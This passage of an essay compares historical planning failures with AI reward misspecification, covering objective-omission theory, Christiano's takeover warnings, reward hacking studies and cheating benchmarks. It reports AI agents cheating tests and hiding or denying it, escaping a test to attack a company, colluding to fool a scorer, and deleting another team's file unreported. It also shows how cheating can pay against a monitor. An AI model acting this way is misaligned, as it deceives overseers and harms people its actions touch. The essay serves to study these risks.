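The timber example shows value rising and then falling, but it does not show unlimited harm, because the other goods cannot fall below zero, where the formula still gives a value of 3.16. If those goods included the estate's only food, running out would be much worse than a value of 3.16 implies.

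Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a website that recommends articles or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. They can easily measure revenue but can hardly measure well-being. If they put only two of the four in the objective, total value eventually falls below where it started, whichever two they choose.

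One remedy is to make the robot hold every omitted feature at its present level, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. This would stop the robot on the estate at once, because all ten units are in use. But if the estate began with one unit of timber, seven of other goods and two idle, the robot could plant the idle land and raise true value from 3.65 to 4.38. English hospitals had similar slack when they cut waiting times. The remedy is hard to apply because designers would have to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down.

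Another remedy is for the person to inspect the results regularly and change the objective or switch the robot off. This is not enough against the worst possible robot, which could destroy a great deal for a tiny gain before the first inspection. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot gives up an omitted good only when doing so helps its objective. If that objective lists whatever people would currently gain most from having more of, small changes are sure to be improvements, and the person can revise the list before they become harmful. An owner who checks the estate after every unit can stop at five, but by nine only timber is left. This remedy therefore works only if the robot changes things slowly compared with the inspections and does not interfere with them.

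In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome, though each is hard to carry out.

### Which historical cases fit

The table compares the cases with the model's main assumptions. The last column is a judgement.

| Case | Did gains in the target come at the expense of an omitted good? | Did officials push as far as they could? | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aral Sea | Yes, irrigation water could not reach the lake | Yes, until almost no river water arrived in some years | Close |
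| German spruce forests | Yes, dense spruce left little to graze or gather | Largely | Close |
| Soviet grain collection | Yes, peasants needed the grain to eat | Nearly, with some cuts in 1932 | Close |
| Operation Speedy Express | Partly, since dead civilians raised the count | Yes | Partial |
| Soviet factory targets | Often, as with quality and variety | No, managers stopped just above the plan | Partial |
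| Bali and the sparrow campaign | No, the policies reduced the harvest itself | Officials reversed them | Poor |
| Northern cod | The plan included the stock, but estimates were wrong | No, the rule was cautious | Poor |
| Smallpox and the four-hour target | Only a little | No, both had a natural stopping point | Poor |

Even the cases that fit closely do not fit perfectly. Soviet specialists gave the Aral Sea a low value, which is slightly different from leaving it out. The Soviet famine best illustrates the condition for extreme harm, because losing food is tolerable at first but eventually fatal.

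The model also leaves out false reports and mistaken beliefs. Its robot always gets more of what it pursues, whereas Mao wanted more grain and got less. The Great Leap Forward, the deadliest case in the record, is therefore only partly an example of the theorem.

### Christiano's argument about what people can measure

AI may be much better than any ministry at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, argued that this could gradually cause people to lose control over society's direction.

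Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and raising reported life satisfaction is easier than helping people live well.

Organizations already favour goals that are easier to measure. Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency, because a computer can search through far more strategies than people can. He calls the result a "slow-rolling catastrophe", in which human reasoning would count for less and less while companies and governments continued to produce good figures.

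The historical cases support the beginning of this argument better than the end. American police and Soviet factories learned to improve their figures without improving what the figures were meant to measure. But people usually kept enough power to change the goal eventually, even if too late. In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that the slow version would last. He argued that people would use AI systems to repair the damage if the systems were mostly doing what people wanted, and that if people had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly all control.

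By November 2026 Christiano was warning of something faster. He began a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", by which he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody could stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

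According to the account of the lectures in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned that training rewards a system for scoring well, which is different from teaching it to help people, and that systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano gave an example from a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. An agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a public website to complete a challenge, then tried to hide what it had done. It also created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and tried to persuade the software's maintainer that the request was reasonable.

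Christiano's probabilities are one expert's judgement, and the history of forests and fisheries cannot confirm or refute them. The Aral Sea shrank because planners wanted cotton, but that case involved no AI system that could act to stop people from refilling it.

### Incomplete objectives and badly learned ones

A takeover of the kind Christiano describes would probably involve more than a value missing from the objective. An AI system can do harm because its developers left something out of the score, and learning that score perfectly would not prevent the harm. It can also do harm because it learned the wrong goal from a complete score.

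OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early case in which a program learning to play a boat-racing game earned more points by circling and hitting the same targets than by finishing the race. The program had learned the scoring system well, but points were a poor proxy for winning.

A badly learned goal may be much harder to notice. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) imagines a model that could pass a programming test by writing the expected answers into its code. The model reasons that a grader would probably catch this, so it solves the problem properly. Its developers get the behaviour they wanted, but only because the model expects somebody to check. Meinke calls this reward seeking, and distinguishes it from reward hacking, which means scoring well through actions the designers did not intend, as the boat did without any concept of reward.

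The Chinese officials who cleaned up rivers mainly upstream of monitoring stations are a fairly close human equivalent of Meinke's model.

Adding the missing value to the score could have fixed the boat's behavior, but it would not help with a model that already understands the whole goal and follows it only when inspected. The theorem does not cover this problem because its robot always pursues exactly the objective it receives. Researchers would need to know what training actually teaches. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures during training make unwanted traits more common.

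Christiano made a similar distinction in replies to readers of his 2019 post. He thought that if specifying goals were the only problem, developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for instance by rewarding actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. The videos might still look fine after things had gone badly wrong in ways people could not understand. He thought the danger of AI killing everyone came from systems that had learned the wrong goals in training. The record of human planners is therefore more relevant to the slow catastrophe Christiano described than to his warning about takeover.

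### What restrained human planners

Planners were human, so they knew without being told that people need food, clean air and company. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare an AI system's objective to a contract, because neither can cover every situation. People fill the gaps in contracts with shared norms. A driver who has agreed to deliver parcels quickly does not cut across a playground, although the contract doesn't mention playgrounds. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need to do the same, by giving a lower score to actions that the people around them consider wrong.

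The cases suggest that sharing human needs and norms restrained planners only weakly when it mattered most. Soviet officials knew what hunger was and still took the grain, and their leaders were in no danger of starving. Current AI systems have also learned a great deal about human norms from human writing, so they are less alien than the robot in the theorem. But they still differ from human planners in an important way, because a machine that poisoned all the water would not lose anything it needs to survive.

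Planners also depended on thousands of people to carry out their plans, and many of those people, such as Tanzanian villagers and Soviet farming families, quietly resisted the plans or repaired their flaws. AI agents might not provide the same protection. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six leading models, to test whether the agents copied one another's cheating.

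When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. The effect carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Rejecting the cheat did not reliably prevent cheating, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down.

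The instruction almost invited agents to cheat, so the 33% is a poor guide to their behavior in ordinary work. The large increase after they saw a cheat is harder to dismiss. Human subordinates can also spread fraud, as they did in Ryazan, but in Kirov most would not take the risk.

AI systems still depend on people for electricity, computer chips and most physical work, so for now people could refuse to cooperate. That protection may fade, because workers who no longer know how to run a factory cannot threaten to strike. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said the most likely dangerous scenarios involve a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains.

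Speed is another difference. The Aral Sea shrank over decades, which gave its defenders time to collect evidence. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee holds only if little changes between inspections, and AI agents can be difficult to inspect in time. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately looked for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer, exchanging more than 70,000 messages, too many for any human supervisor to read as they arrived.

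Software can be much quicker to correct than a forest or a sea. A company can withdraw a model in a day, while a new stand of oak takes more than a century to mature. This advantage depends on somebody noticing the problem while the company can still switch the model off, and before the model has done lasting physical damage. Even noticing early may not be enough, since early warnings did not save the Aral Sea.

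### What AI developers can do that planners could not

A forester's yield table contained no information about mushrooms or grazing. A language model can list what villagers would lose if spruce replaced their oaks, and developers can ask for that list before they act. That gives the model an advantage over the robot in the theorem, which has no information about why the omitted features matter.

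But officials in most of the historical cases also knew what they were damaging. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training can likewise produce AI systems that understand a safety rule but treat it as an obstacle. Suppose that an honest attempt at a task scores 5 points on average and a cheating one scores 10, and that a monitor deducts 15 points for each cheat it detects. If it catches one cheat in five, cheating scores an average of 10 − 0.2 × 15, or 7 points. Honest attempts score higher on average only if the monitor catches more than a third of the cheats, however well the system understands the rule.

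Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A model might deny cheating because it cannot report accurately on its own actions, so the denials don't prove that it understood the rules. Still, they give little reason to rely on a model to point out what its instructions left out.

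Developers also don't have to state their goals as a single number. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. OpenAI removed much of its detailed style guidance because it thinks more capable models need to use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Soviet factory directors received nothing comparable, but this room for judgement resembles the discretion that helped field staff in foreign aid. Nobody yet knows whether AI systems will use it as well.

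The values still have to influence training. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that reinforcement learning, an important part of training leading models, uses a reward function to score each attempt. If developers base that score on five values, they have to trade one against another, much as the Human Development Index trades income against years of life. A score for care also records only what looked like care to the grader. A longer list should leave out less than a single target, but a gap remains between the values and the score.

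Testing is a clearer advantage. Developers can put an agent through the same simulated job many times before they release it, whereas Mao could not simulate the Great Leap Forward before imposing it on China. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes 25 scenarios that test how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

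One scenario closely resembles the historical cases. A user asked an agent to free space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent's target was free space, which left the value of the other team's work unmeasured.

The estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance, so training agents on scores does not seem to make frequent cheating unavoidable. Even an agent that cheated in only 0.8% of tasks would cheat 8,000 times in a million tasks. Gray Swan's scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, so the rate in everyday work may be lower.

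Tests also have limits that more runs cannot fix. Gray Swan records what agents do, so it would give the same score to an honest agent and to one that behaves well because it expects a grader to catch it. Baum warns that a system able to distinguish safety training from ordinary work may learn to obey the rules only during safety training, and a system that could recognize a test might obey them only during tests. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but this does not stop a system from recognizing a test. Testing can itself be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and no safe test can reproduce a situation in which a system really could take control.

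Finally, developers can revise the training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma oneself. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Much the same happened in Texarkana when contractors taught children the answers to the final test.

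Those experiments are good evidence that training on reasons can carry over to situations the training did not cover. Other revisions can make matters worse. According to Hu and colleagues, penalizing a model whenever an automatic monitor detects cheating can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Their alternative confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and removes that set after training. In their experiments, which used only small models and simple monitors, this could prevent even cheating that the monitors failed to detect, and the model still learned the task.

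According to Patel, Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for cheating will help for the next few generations of models. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans).

Developers must also be willing to use their power to revise a system. Canadian ministers put jobs first even after scientists had corrected their estimates of northern cod. An AI company may face similar pressure if a model turns out to be unsafe after customers have come to rely on it.
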